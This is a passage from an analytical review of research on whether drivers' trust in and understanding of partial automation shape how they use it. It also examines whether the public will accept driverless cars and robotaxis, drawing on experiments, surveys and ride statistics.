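If distrust spreads from one part of the tool to another, as it did within the pump in the milk plant, the faulty display should lower trust in the advisories without making them any worse. Researchers would first have to check that trust had fallen. If the trust view is right, controllers will then override more of the advisories that differ from their preference, with little change for those that match. If trust falls but overriding stays the same, that would count against the trust view. If controllers override the unfamiliar turns more often than the familiar ones, however much they trust the advisories,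 that would support strategic conformance.

Comparing each controller with herself would also make the experiment practical. A study that only compared controllers with each other would need about 350 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15. Adding a few unsafe advisories to the test would show whether controllers with more trust also override fewer of them.

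## Whether drivers who understand partial automation use it better

Trust ratings are a poor predictor of how much people use automation, and knowledge of a system may be no better. A driver who learns where her car's automatic steering fails has a reason to switch it off there, but she may also use it more elsewhere, so her total use might not change.

For example, suppose Dana and Emil each drive 100 kilometres a week. Eighty are on open motorway, where their cars' partial automation works well, and 20 are through roadworks, where it does not. Dana switches the system on for 60 of the motorway kilometres and 15 of those in roadworks. Emil uses it for 75 motorway kilometres and never in roadworks. Both use it for 75 kilometres, but they differ in selectivity:

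Selectivity = share of suitable driving with the system on − share of unsuitable driving with it on

Dana's selectivity is 75% − 75%, or zero, and Emil's is 94 percentage points. If understanding matters most, drivers who understand the system better should behave like Emil. Critics say people can know a limit and still not act on it. Drivers can also be selective without switching the automation off, by watching the road more closely where the system might fail.

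### Three descriptions of the same cruise control

In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave drivers different descriptions of the same system. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a distance from the car ahead. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over.

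The researchers formed three matched groups of 17 from 396 applicants. One group read a correct description, another read an idealised one that left out the problems, and the third read about problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, with a visual task to do on the side. Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, uses how much of this task they completed as a measure of caution, because drivers who expect trouble should put it off.

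| Description | Rated trust and acceptance | Caution where the system might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Present before the first problem |
| Idealised | Fell steadily, with no recovery | Only after the first problem |
| With problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose | Faded by the second drive |

Experience corrected the drivers' mental models in all three groups. As this happened, drivers given the idealised description lost trust in the automation, while the correctly informed drivers gained trust even though they encountered the same problems.

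A failure costs less trust if the driver has already allowed for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver sees a 20% chance that her system has serious faults that the manual leaves out. If it has, it will lose track of the car ahead in 30% of sharp bends, and otherwise in only 1%. After she has seen this happen once, Bayes' rule gives:

Chance of hidden faults = (0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.88

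Another driver's manual warns that the system loses track in 30% of sharp bends. She would expect this warning whether or not the manual leaves out other faults, so her estimate of the chance that it leaves some out stays at 20%.

The correctly informed drivers trusted the system more with each drive, yet did less of the side task in situations where the system might fail. This is good evidence that understanding makes people more selective, but the experiment measured how drivers divided their attention, not how often they chose to switch the system on.

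Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, followed 15 new users on real roads. The drivers first read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. Trust and acceptance followed a power law, in which early drives matter most:

Trust on drive n = trust on drive 1 × n^b

For instance, if trust starts at 3.5 out of 5 and b is 0.1, the second drive adds 0.25 points and the tenth adds only 0.05. In the study, both ratings levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours of driving.

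In both studies, drivers tended to forget limits they had read about but never experienced. This is sensible if the limit does not exist, as with the invented problems in the simulator, but dangerous if it is real and rare. Beggiato's thesis therefore recommends that cars occasionally remind drivers of real but rare limits.

### When the cruise control fails

Other cruise-control studies also suggest that understanding the system helps drivers. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) tested 26 people, some of whom already used the system. Their mental models of it influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it had no detectable effect. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust.

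*Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) reviews similar work. In a simulator study by Gaspar, drivers with strong mental models responded faster when the system failed to detect something ahead. In a survey by Dickie and Boyle, drivers who did not know the limits of cruise control, or were unsure of them, were more willing to use it in situations it could not handle. The survey comes closest to measuring whether drivers use automation selectively, but it recorded what drivers said they would do rather than what they did.

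### Trust before and after a first drive

Drivers can also learn to tell situations apart by trying a partially automated car. Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, studied 106 employees of the Dutch road authority who had never been in a Level 2 car. Each drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, an urban road and a rural road, with an expert in the front passenger seat. The cars were 2016 models from Tesla, Mercedes and Volvo.

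Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the system to handle each of 12 situations without their taking over. They did this before the session, just after it and two weeks later. The table shows six of the situations.

| Situation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motorway traffic | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 |
| The car in front brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
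| A curve on the motorway | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| The lane ends | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| A deer crosses | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Driving at night | 3.61 | 3.28 | 3.26 |

Average trust across all 12 situations hardly changed, falling from 3.29 to 3.10. All the cars could handle the first two situations in the table, but they sometimes left their lane in tight curves and could not handle the ending lane or the deer. The gap in trust between these two groups of situations grew from about 0.8 points to 1.9, so the drivers' trust had better resolution, in Lee and See's terms. Asking drivers only one question about their trust in the car would have revealed almost none of this change.

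None of the participants encountered a deer or drove at night, so they may have inferred these limits from what they had seen, or the expert may have told them. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the drive from the effects of the expert's comments and the introductory talk. They also did not record whether anyone used the cars differently as a result.

### What 287 owners knew

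Huang and colleagues surveyed people with more experience, 287 Chinese owners of cars with advanced Level 2 systems. These systems can also change lanes by themselves, for example, or recognise traffic lights. The owners rated 49 statements about their system from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Each answer earned up to 100 points:

Score = 100 × (5 − distance from the correct answer) ÷ 5

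If a statement is true, the correct answer is 6, so an owner who chooses 4 is two steps away and scores 60. The average over all statements was 60.4, about what an owner would score by leaning only slightly toward the correct answer on every statement.

The researchers then sorted the owners by their pattern of knowledge:

| Knowledge | Owners |
|---|---|
| Weak | 80 (28%) |
| Medium | 124 (43%) |
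| Strong overall, but weak on lane centring | 56 (20%) |
| Strong on both cruise control and lane centring | 27 (9%) |

Among owners with less than a month's experience, those with medium knowledge trusted their systems most. Huang and colleagues suggest that the best-informed owners trusted them less because they were more aware of the limits. Among owners with more than a year's experience, trust did not differ significantly between the knowledge groups. Among owners with weak knowledge, trust was 0.9 points higher on a five-point scale for those with more than a year's experience than for those with less than a month's.

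If people come to trust a system through months of uneventful driving, regardless of how well they understand it, they may trust it too much. The survey is weak evidence for this. Only 23 owners had less than a month's experience, about six per group, and the researchers compared different people at each stage instead of following the same people over time. The survey also did not measure how anyone drove.

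### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether drivers act on a limit they have been told about. Volvo employees spent 30 minutes on a test track supervising a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly as it followed another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour. The car in front then swerved around a stationary object, either a car-shaped balloon or a full garbage bag.

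In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions and the car braked by itself. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the object appeared. Only six steered away from it.

In the next two experiments, the car did not brake, and the drivers had fuller instructions. They also received reminders if they stopped watching the road or, in one group, let go of the wheel.

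| Instructions | Reminders | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Watch the road | 16 | 5 |
| Half an hour of classroom training | Watch the road | 30 | 7 |
| Half an hour of classroom training | Watch the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object. The drivers had been told in classroom training that the car would not detect objects in the road and that they would have to brake or steer. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reports that 95% of those who crashed had nevertheless expected the car to act.

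These drivers apparently knew the limit as a general fact but did not apply it to the object in front of them. The car had kept its lane and its distance without a mistake for half an hour, which was good evidence that it could follow another car but no evidence that it would stop for a garbage bag. One driver reported trusting the car because it "had acted error-free during the drive thus far".

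Waiting to see what the car would do left little time. The object came fully into view about 60 metres ahead. At 70 kilometres an hour (19.4 metres per second), with hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, the time left to start braking is:

Time = (60 − 19.4² ÷ 16) ÷ 19.4 = 1.9 seconds

A driver who gave the car two seconds to respond could no longer stop in time, but might still have been able to steer around the object. Consistent with this, 11 of the 16 drivers who crashed after classroom training said they had realised too late that they needed to act.

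Attention still mattered. In the last five seconds, 38% of those 16 drivers looked away, compared with 7% of those who avoided the object. Holding the wheel did not help; seven of the nine drivers who crashed in that group had their hands on it.

The experiments do not rule out a benefit from training. In the fairest comparison, drivers had the same reminders and encountered the same garbage bag. Five of 16 hit it after reading the manual, compared with four of 15 after the classroom training. A study would need about 130 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a drop in the crash rate from 28% to 14%. The drivers also knew they were in an experiment, and some thought hitting the object would be harmless.

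Pipkorn and colleagues found that only drivers who reported high trust crashed, whereas Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that trust made no difference. These findings may not conflict, because Pipkorn and colleagues asked drivers after the event how far they had trusted the car to handle that particular situation. Their answers are closer to a prediction about one object than to a general attitude, and the crash may have influenced them. That prediction is part of the driver's mental model, so these results support the understanding view as much as the trust view, provided that "understanding" means what the driver expects at that moment.

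### Training that raised expectations

Training can also make drivers less careful. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, a study for the US road-safety regulator, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested 96 drivers in a modified car. They set its steering assistance to high or low capability and trained each driver to expect one or the other, regardless of the actual setting, so half the drivers had the wrong expectation.

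On public roads, drivers trained to expect more of the automation were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, however capable their car's system was. On a test track, the car then either left its lane or approached a slow vehicle that had been hidden behind another car. Neither the training nor the system's capability affected how quickly drivers responded.

After that surprise, drivers in every group were more likely to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, although the trust they reported did not change significantly. But one bad experience may not prepare people for a different one. In the Volvo experiment with the two-page manual, the car drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before the garbage bag appeared, and nearly a third of the drivers still hit the bag.

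### Why drivers switch the system off

In everyday driving, people override partial automation for many reasons besides knowing its limits. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey of owners. About 89% agreed that they trusted the car to keep its speed and distance, but 41% were at times unwilling to hand over control, and 27% sometimes hesitated to switch the system on. The benefits people expected from the system predicted their reported use better than trust did. Many respondents came from Tesla owners' groups or worked for Toyota, so they may have been keener on the technology than most drivers.

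In *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024) interviewed 103 users of partial automation about Tesla's Autopilot and a test version of its more capable successor, Full Self-Driving. Earlier analysis by Nordhoff had found that bad weather and road design contributed to drivers switching the system off. One would expect both reasons from drivers who know where the system struggles.

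But a correct mental model did not guarantee proper use. Tesla had warned users of the test version by email that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". The driver quoted in the study's title admitted to trusting Autopilot too much and using it "too liberally". More information is unlikely to help this driver, who already understood the problem.

Nordhoff's *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* describes drivers who accidentally turned Autopilot off when they nudged the steering wheel to prove they were holding it. Others stopped paying attention until the car turned Autopilot off. A researcher who counted every disengagement as an override would therefore combine drivers' deliberate decisions with accidents and automatic shutoffs. If attentive drivers hold the wheel more firmly, they might turn the system off by accident more often and so appear to distrust it most.

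### Crashes and newer systems

Pipkorn and colleagues cite three investigations of real crashes, published by the US National Transportation Safety Board between 2017 and 2019, that also found long periods of hands-off driving in cars with partial automation.

In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, and the driver two-thirds. The driver had Autopilot on and was reaching for a dropped phone when his car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman beside it. He testified that he had believed the car would brake for an obstacle. Tesla argued that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrides the cruise control. If so, he was overriding part of the system while relying on it to brake. The jury was deciding liability, so its verdict doesn't show whether a better explanation of Autopilot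 would have changed what he did.

Most of the studies above used cars or simulated systems from before 2020, and what drivers correctly knew about those systems could be wrong for newer ones. None of the cars in Walker and colleagues' study could detect a deer, but Mercedes and Volvo added animal detection in their 2017 models. A driver who assumed those models couldn't detect animals would trust them too little. Manufacturers also change what a car can do through software updates, as Huang and colleagues point out, so owners may have to relearn the limits of a car they already own.

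Some newer Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel while they supervise. In 2026, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared such a system with manual driving in a simulator, by day and at night. When hazards materialised, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, drivers using the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later and with less time to collision (the distance to the hazard divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it). Most drivers acted ahead of the hazard when they drove manually. The delay may come from the automation itself and not from having free hands, since requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no difference in the Volvo experiments, although those experiments did not include a comparison with manual driving.

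### Measuring selectivity on the road

Researchers could settle much of this by following new owners for a year. They would randomly assign owners to receive the usual manual, practical training in the system's limits, or the same training plus a short message on the display as the car approached a situation it handled badly. The cars would record where the system was on, where the driver was looking, and whether the driver or the car ended each session. The researchers would test the owners' knowledge every few months and after each software update.

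If the understanding view is right, the trained drivers will be more selective than the first group, even if all three groups use the system for the same number of kilometres. If the trained drivers know more but are no more selective, the critics are right that knowing a limit is not enough. If only the drivers who receive messages become more selective, the difficulty would be remembering the limit at the right moment, which cars could help with. A final session on a test track, with at least 130 drivers in each group and an obstacle the car does not detect, would show whether selective drivers also brake in time.

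## Whether people will accept cars that drive themselves

Drivers who doubt a partially automated car can watch it and take over, but nobody has to watch a driverless taxi, and its passengers normally cannot take over. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

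People may reject a self-driving car because they don't trust it, don't understand it, or don't want to give up control. If trust is the problem, a good safety record should win them over. If understanding is the problem, explaining what the car can and cannot do should change their minds, though it may make some people less willing to accept the car. If they want control, neither will help much, but a steering wheel that lets them take over might.

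In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,002 US adults whether they would choose a taxi with a human driver or a driverless one if cost and convenience were equal. Of these, 78% chose the human driver and 9% chose the driverless taxi. Passengers drive neither taxi, so unwillingness to give up the wheel cannot explain the gap. Some people may still want a degree of control, though, such as being able to ask a human driver to slow down or stop.

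### The technology acceptance model

Most research on the question uses surveys based on the technology acceptance model, which Davis introduced in 1989. In this model, people's intention to use a technology depends on how useful and easy to use they think it is, and that intention leads to use. People also find a technology more useful if they find it easy to use, because they get more out of it. Researchers who study automated cars usually add trust to the model.

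Respondents rate their agreement with statements about each factor, and the researchers estimate all the links together, a method called structural equation modelling. Leaving out other factors, the links are:

Ease of use = a × Trust

Usefulness = b × Trust + c × Ease of use

Intention = d × Trust + e × Usefulness + f × Ease of use

All variables are measured in standard deviations. If d is 0.2 and two people find the car equally useful and easy to use, the one whose trust is one standard deviation higher has an intention to use it that is 0.2 standard deviations higher.

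*Promoting Sustainable Transportation* (2024) applied an extended version of this model to 392 car owners in 11 Chinese cities. The estimates were a = 0.15, b = 0.18, c = 0.23, d = 0.20, e = 0.20 and f = 0.12. Trust therefore affects intention directly and also through the other two beliefs:

Total weight of trust = d + (b × e) + (a × f) + (a × c × e) = 0.26

The same calculation gives 0.20 for usefulness and 0.17 for ease of use, both slightly lower than the figure for trust. But the model explained only about 14% of the variance in intention, so most of the differences in owners' intentions had other causes.

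The survey also compared owners by how much of the driving they wanted to share with the car:

| Level the owner preferred | Owners | Average age | Direct weight of trust | Direct weight of ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 42.5 | 0.45 | Not significant |
| 1 or 2 | 138 | 42.8 | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.20 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 208 | 30.0 | 0.21 | 0.09 (not significant) |

The researchers conclude that trust matters more, and ease of use less, as the car does more of the driving. The table supports this only weakly. Trust had the most weight among owners who wanted no automation at all, and the researchers suggest that these owners were thinking of their car's mechanical reliability. The weights for trust in the middle and last groups differ by 0.08, which is less than the standard error of that difference, about 0.11. This estimate takes the standard error of each weight as very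 roughly 1 ÷ √n, or 0.09 for the middle group and 0.07 for the last. The owners also sorted themselves into the groups, so age or enthusiasm for technology could explain any real difference. Assigning each owner a level of automation at random and asking about that level would have been a fairer test.

Models of this kind can include a chain of mediators. Kenesei, Kökény and colleagues (2025), in *The central role of trust and perceived risk*, conclude from a survey that people will accept automated cars that work well and take no effort to use only if these qualities also raise trust, which then lowers the perceived risk. That order is plausible, but it comes from the researchers' theory, and a single survey cannot confirm it. Someone who already wants a self-driving car may rate it as safe and trustworthy for that reason, which would produce much the same correlations.

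### Calling the AI trustworthy

An experiment could test whether trust comes before the intention to use self-driving cars by changing people's trust and checking whether their intentions change too. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy tried to change people's view of car AI with a label. In their online study, 478 people read a text about guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". They then judged three scenarios involving driver-assistance AI and answered eight questions based on the technology acceptance model.

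The label made no significant difference to the overall acceptance score or to people's intention to use the technology, but it did affect two of the eight answers. People who had read about trustworthy AI expected it to be easier to learn (p = 0.048) and agreed more that it cares about our well-being (p = 0.003). A standard correction for eight tests requires p to be below about 0.006, so only the well-being result remains significant. Even that result may reflect the text they had read, which said that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms.

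Participants rated the AI's competence and how well it served their interests about the same under either label, so the label hardly changed their trust. The result therefore does not show that trust is unimportant for acceptance. It does suggest that calling an AI trustworthy is unlikely to win over many users for manufacturers and regulators.

### Trust and knowledge across many surveys

Two meta-analyses combine surveys of this kind. For the first, *Users' acceptance of private automated vehicles*, Kaye, Somoray and colleagues started with 2,354 articles and kept 35 on privately used cars at Levels 3 to 5. They measured acceptance as attitudes, intentions or willingness to use such cars. For each factor, they calculated a pooled correlation, an average across studies that gives more weight to the more precise ones.

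People who trusted automated cars more had stronger intentions to use them. So did people who thought the cars useful and easy to use, who believed others would approve, or who liked thrills. Age made no significant difference. People who knew more about automated cars were less inclined to use one, and this correlation was significant.

The second meta-analysis, *User acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Chen, Slade and colleagues, 2025), is larger and more recent, combining 107 studies and adding 20 long interviews. Usefulness and trust still mattered, but ease of use had only a weak effect. That makes sense for a car that does all the driving, because the passenger has little to learn. "Perceived behavioural control", which means people's belief that they would be able to use the car, not who steers it, also had a weak effect. But Chen, Slade and colleagues do identify loss of personal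 control, loss of autonomy and what people learn from others as critical influences on adoption.

The negative correlation with knowledge casts doubt on the idea that public education will get more people to use driverless cars. People who know more may be more aware of what can go wrong. Huang and colleagues' survey also found that the best-informed new owners of partially automated cars trusted them less than those with medium knowledge. But in *Promoting Sustainable Transportation*, owners with more "AI literacy" trusted automated cars more, with a coefficient of 0.16. That study defined AI literacy as skill in recognising, using and judging AI, which is different from knowing where a particular car fails.

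In *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), a survey by the US market-research company JD Power, 58% of 2,898 vehicle owners correctly identified full automation, up from 43% in 2024. The company's index of comfort and purchase intent stayed at 39 out of 100 over the same period, so people can evidently learn what a self-driving car is without becoming keener on it.

Understanding could still have a modest effect. Suppose owners who can identify full automation score 10 points higher on the index because they understand it. If their share rose by 15 percentage points, the index would rise by only 1.5 points, and an unrelated loss of confidence, for example after news of a crash, could easily cancel that. Recognising a definition also takes much less understanding than knowing how a car performs in heavy rain.

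### Cars that respondents have never ridden in

All this evidence concerns what people say they would do, mostly without experience of driverless cars. Only 5% of the adults in the Pew survey had ever ridden in one, and the others may have imagined quite different cars. In the YouGov poll, 53% said they would not be comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances, 11% said they would be comfortable regardless of conditions, and 29% said they would be comfortable only in good weather. Someone in that last group could answer yes or no to a general question, depending on the weather they had in mind.

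The purpose of the trip matters too. In the JD Power survey, 54% of owners had high trust in a self-driving car for picking up food, but only 31% for transporting children. The owner gives up control in both cases, so the difference must come from the consequences of a failure.

Asking about trust and intention in the same questionnaire can also create a correlation between them. Suppose 30% of the variance in each rating reflects a general enthusiasm for technology, and the ratings have nothing else in common. They will still correlate at 0.30, as high as many real correlations in this field. A respondent can also say she would use a driverless car without having to wait for it, pay for it or get in. Patton found only a weak link between trust and behavior in studies that recorded what people did.

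### American drivers, 2019 to 2025

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety asked between 1,804 and 2,218 US drivers the same questions each year from 2019 to 2025. Drivers most often said they would be comfortable owning a car with Level 2 or Level 3 automation. Depending on the year, 20% to 26% chose Level 2 and 23% to 24% chose Level 3. The preference for Level 2 rose significantly over the period, and no other level showed a significant trend.

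Drivers increasingly trusted Level 2 cars to prevent crashes but lost trust in Level 4 and 5 cars. In 2025, 81% were very or extremely concerned that a Level 5 car might malfunction, compared with 47% for a Level 2 car.

Drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains but less comfortable with fully automated private cars, taxis and buses. A stronger wish to drive cannot explain the drop for buses, because passengers never drove them. Falling trust can explain it, and the AAA Foundation suggests that news coverage has played a part, such as reports of driverless taxis passing stopped school buses. The survey did not test that explanation.

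Because the respondents came from a standing panel, 316 drivers answered once in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025:

| Level first preferred | Drivers | Later chose a lower level | Chose the same | Later chose a higher level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | – | 52% | 48% |
| 1 | 30 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 76 | 20% | 53% | 28% |
| 3 | 70 | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| 4 | 58 | 57% | 33% | 10% |
| 5 | 49 | 57% | 43% | – |

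Most drivers who had preferred Level 4 or 5 moved down, while about half of those at Levels 0 and 1 moved up. Some of this would happen even if nobody's opinion had changed, because drivers at Level 5 can only move down and those at Level 0 can only move up. Slightly careless answers would therefore look like a shift towards the middle.

Comparing the number of drivers who moved in each direction avoids this problem. Of the 107 drivers who first chose Level 4 or 5, 54 later chose a lower level, while only 27 others moved up to Level 4 or 5. The share who preferred those levels fell from 34% to 25%, and a difference this large between the two groups would rarely occur by chance. However, the 316 drivers were not a representative sample.

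All participants watched a video explaining the levels before answering. The analysis then excluded those who said they understood little or nothing about vehicle automation. The falling trust in Levels 4 and 5 was therefore among people who thought they understood the technology, which counts against ignorance as the main reason for it. But the exclusion also removed the people whose reluctance was most likely to come from poor understanding.

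### A first ride in Guangzhou

For *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, Wang, Hu and colleagues took 30 people on their first ride in a driverless car in late 2023. The cars were ordinary commercial taxis run by Pony.ai in Guangzhou, China. Each participant rode in the back through city traffic for about 40 minutes and 15 kilometres, with two experimenters also in the car.

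Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 1.13. Stated willingness to use such taxis instead of ordinary ones, including at a higher price, rose by 0.69 points among the men but did not rise significantly among the women. The researchers found no such difference for trust, so a ride may have increased women's trust without making them more willing to use the service. This is only a possibility, because the study included just ten women.

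Having a driving licence made no detectable difference to trust or willingness. Under Lee and Moray's rule, people who can drive should be harder to persuade, because they compare the car's driving with their own. However, the study included only ten non-drivers, and all the participants, licensed or not, were taxi passengers.

The rise in trust is better evidence than a comparison of riders with non-riders, because the same people answered before and after their ride. But no group answered twice without a ride, so some of the rise could come from participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. All the participants were between 18 and 36. Every ride went smoothly, so the study cannot show how much trust would remain after a sudden stop in the middle of a junction.

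### Half a million rides a week

Driverless taxis are now common enough in some American cities to compare people's opinions of them with their behaviour. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, had opened its service to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its paid rides doubled from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to figures collected by FutureSearch. In November 2026 Waymo still reported "over half a million".

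California's regulator publishes more exact numbers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, which is about 51,000 a day and 50% more than in September 2025.

Use grew quickly while JD Power's index of confidence stayed flat. Both can happen because a small minority can take many rides. In a city of a million adults where only 9% would choose a driverless taxi, those 90,000 people would take 180,000 rides a month if each made one round trip. *Tracking Waymo's appeal*, by YouGov, similarly found in 2026 that Americans' impression of Waymo had worsened while the share who would consider using it had grown.

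Ride totals also depend on how many cars a company runs and where it lets them drive. Waymo's rides in California fell in July and August 2026, and Hubbard links the dip to a pause in its use of freeways that was unrelated to passengers' attitudes. In the third quarter, its cars drove 48% of their miles in the state without a passenger, up from 41% in the second. One possible reason is that the fleet grew faster than demand.

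### Who chooses to ride

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more positive about it than those who have not:

| Survey | Measure | Have ridden | Have not ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Arizona State researchers, February–March 2026 | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |

*America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, describes the results of the second survey, which covered 8,567 US adults. Much of the difference between 40% and 72% probably comes from the wording, since Pew did not count people who were only "somewhat" comfortable.

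An earlier survey found 76% confidence among people who had ridden in a self-driving car and 20% among members of the general public who had not. JD Power (2024) later called experience "a main driver of trust and acceptance". But people who are already comfortable with self-driving cars are also more likely to take a ride, which could explain part of the gap. Companies also have an interest in concluding that a ride changes people's minds.

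Batur and Pendyala's figures show how strong that selection would have to be to explain the whole gap. About 7% of adults had ridden, and 24.7% of all adults were comfortable riding alone. Suppose no ride ever changed anyone's mind:

Comfortable adults who have ridden = (0.72 × 7%) ÷ 24.7% = 20%

Other adults who have ridden = (0.28 × 7%) ÷ 75.3% = 2.6%

For selection alone to explain the gap, comfortable adults would have to be about eight times as likely to have taken a ride. The same survey found differences of about this size between other groups. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 and over (12.8% and 1.1%), and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education. Selection could therefore account for most or all of the gap, although the Guangzhou study suggests that the ride itself has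 some effect.

Riders were also used to letting someone else drive. YipitData compared receipts from 268 people who took up Waymo with those of 9,493 Uber customers in the same areas who never used it. In the first half of 2025, the Waymo group averaged 22.8 ride-hailing trips and the others 12.9. Large numbers of robotaxi rides may be weak evidence of whether drivers will buy a self-driving car, because buyers would be giving up driving themselves rather than replacing a hired driver. In a Gallup poll that UPI reported in April 2026, about 19% of Americans said they would own or lease a driverless car.

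### Riding without the control people want

Batur and Pendyala's survey also suggests that low trust is not the only reason people want to be able to control the car. Riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable. But three quarters of all adults wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and riders were just as likely to want this as non-riders. If low trust were the only reason, riders should have been less likely to want it.

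They had ridden anyway, so people can evidently want a way to take over in an emergency and still use a car that does not offer one. The survey asked about a car in which something has already gone wrong, when even people who trust the car have good reason to want to take over.

In Bekier's studies, air traffic controllers stopped accepting automation once it made the decisions. They may have more at stake than taxi passengers, because they would remain responsible for the traffic, while a passenger isn't responsible for what the car does. American drivers seem closer to the controllers' position than the passengers are, since they prefer Levels 2 and 3, which keep the driver at least as a backup.

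Current evidence suggests that low trust explains more of the reluctance to ride than the other two reasons do. Low trust is consistent with the preference for human taxi drivers, the falling comfort with automated buses and the greater caution about children. The wish for control may matter more for cars that people own, but surveys that mix taxis with private cars cannot show whether it does.

An experiment in a city where driverless taxis have just arrived could test the three explanations against each other. Researchers would recruit residents who have never ridden in one and decide separately, by lot, whether each person receives each of these:

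| What the resident receives | What it should change |
|---|---|
| Regular figures on the taxis' crashes compared with those of human drivers | Trust |
| A lesson on how the car handles difficult situations and when it needs help | Understanding |
| A button in the app that makes the car pull over at once | Control |

The company's records would show who took a paid ride in the next six months. If 10% of residents would have done so anyway, detecting an increase to 15% with 80% probability would take about 1,400 people, with half of them receiving each item. Trust ratings would help interpret the result. If the button increased the number of riders but not their trust, people would be responding to control for its own sake.

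Private cars need a different test because a button is a poor substitute for a steering wheel. A manufacturer could lease the same Level 4 car with and without a steering wheel, at randomly varied prices. How much extra people pay for the wheel would show how much they value control, and researchers could check whether people who trust the car completely still pay extra.
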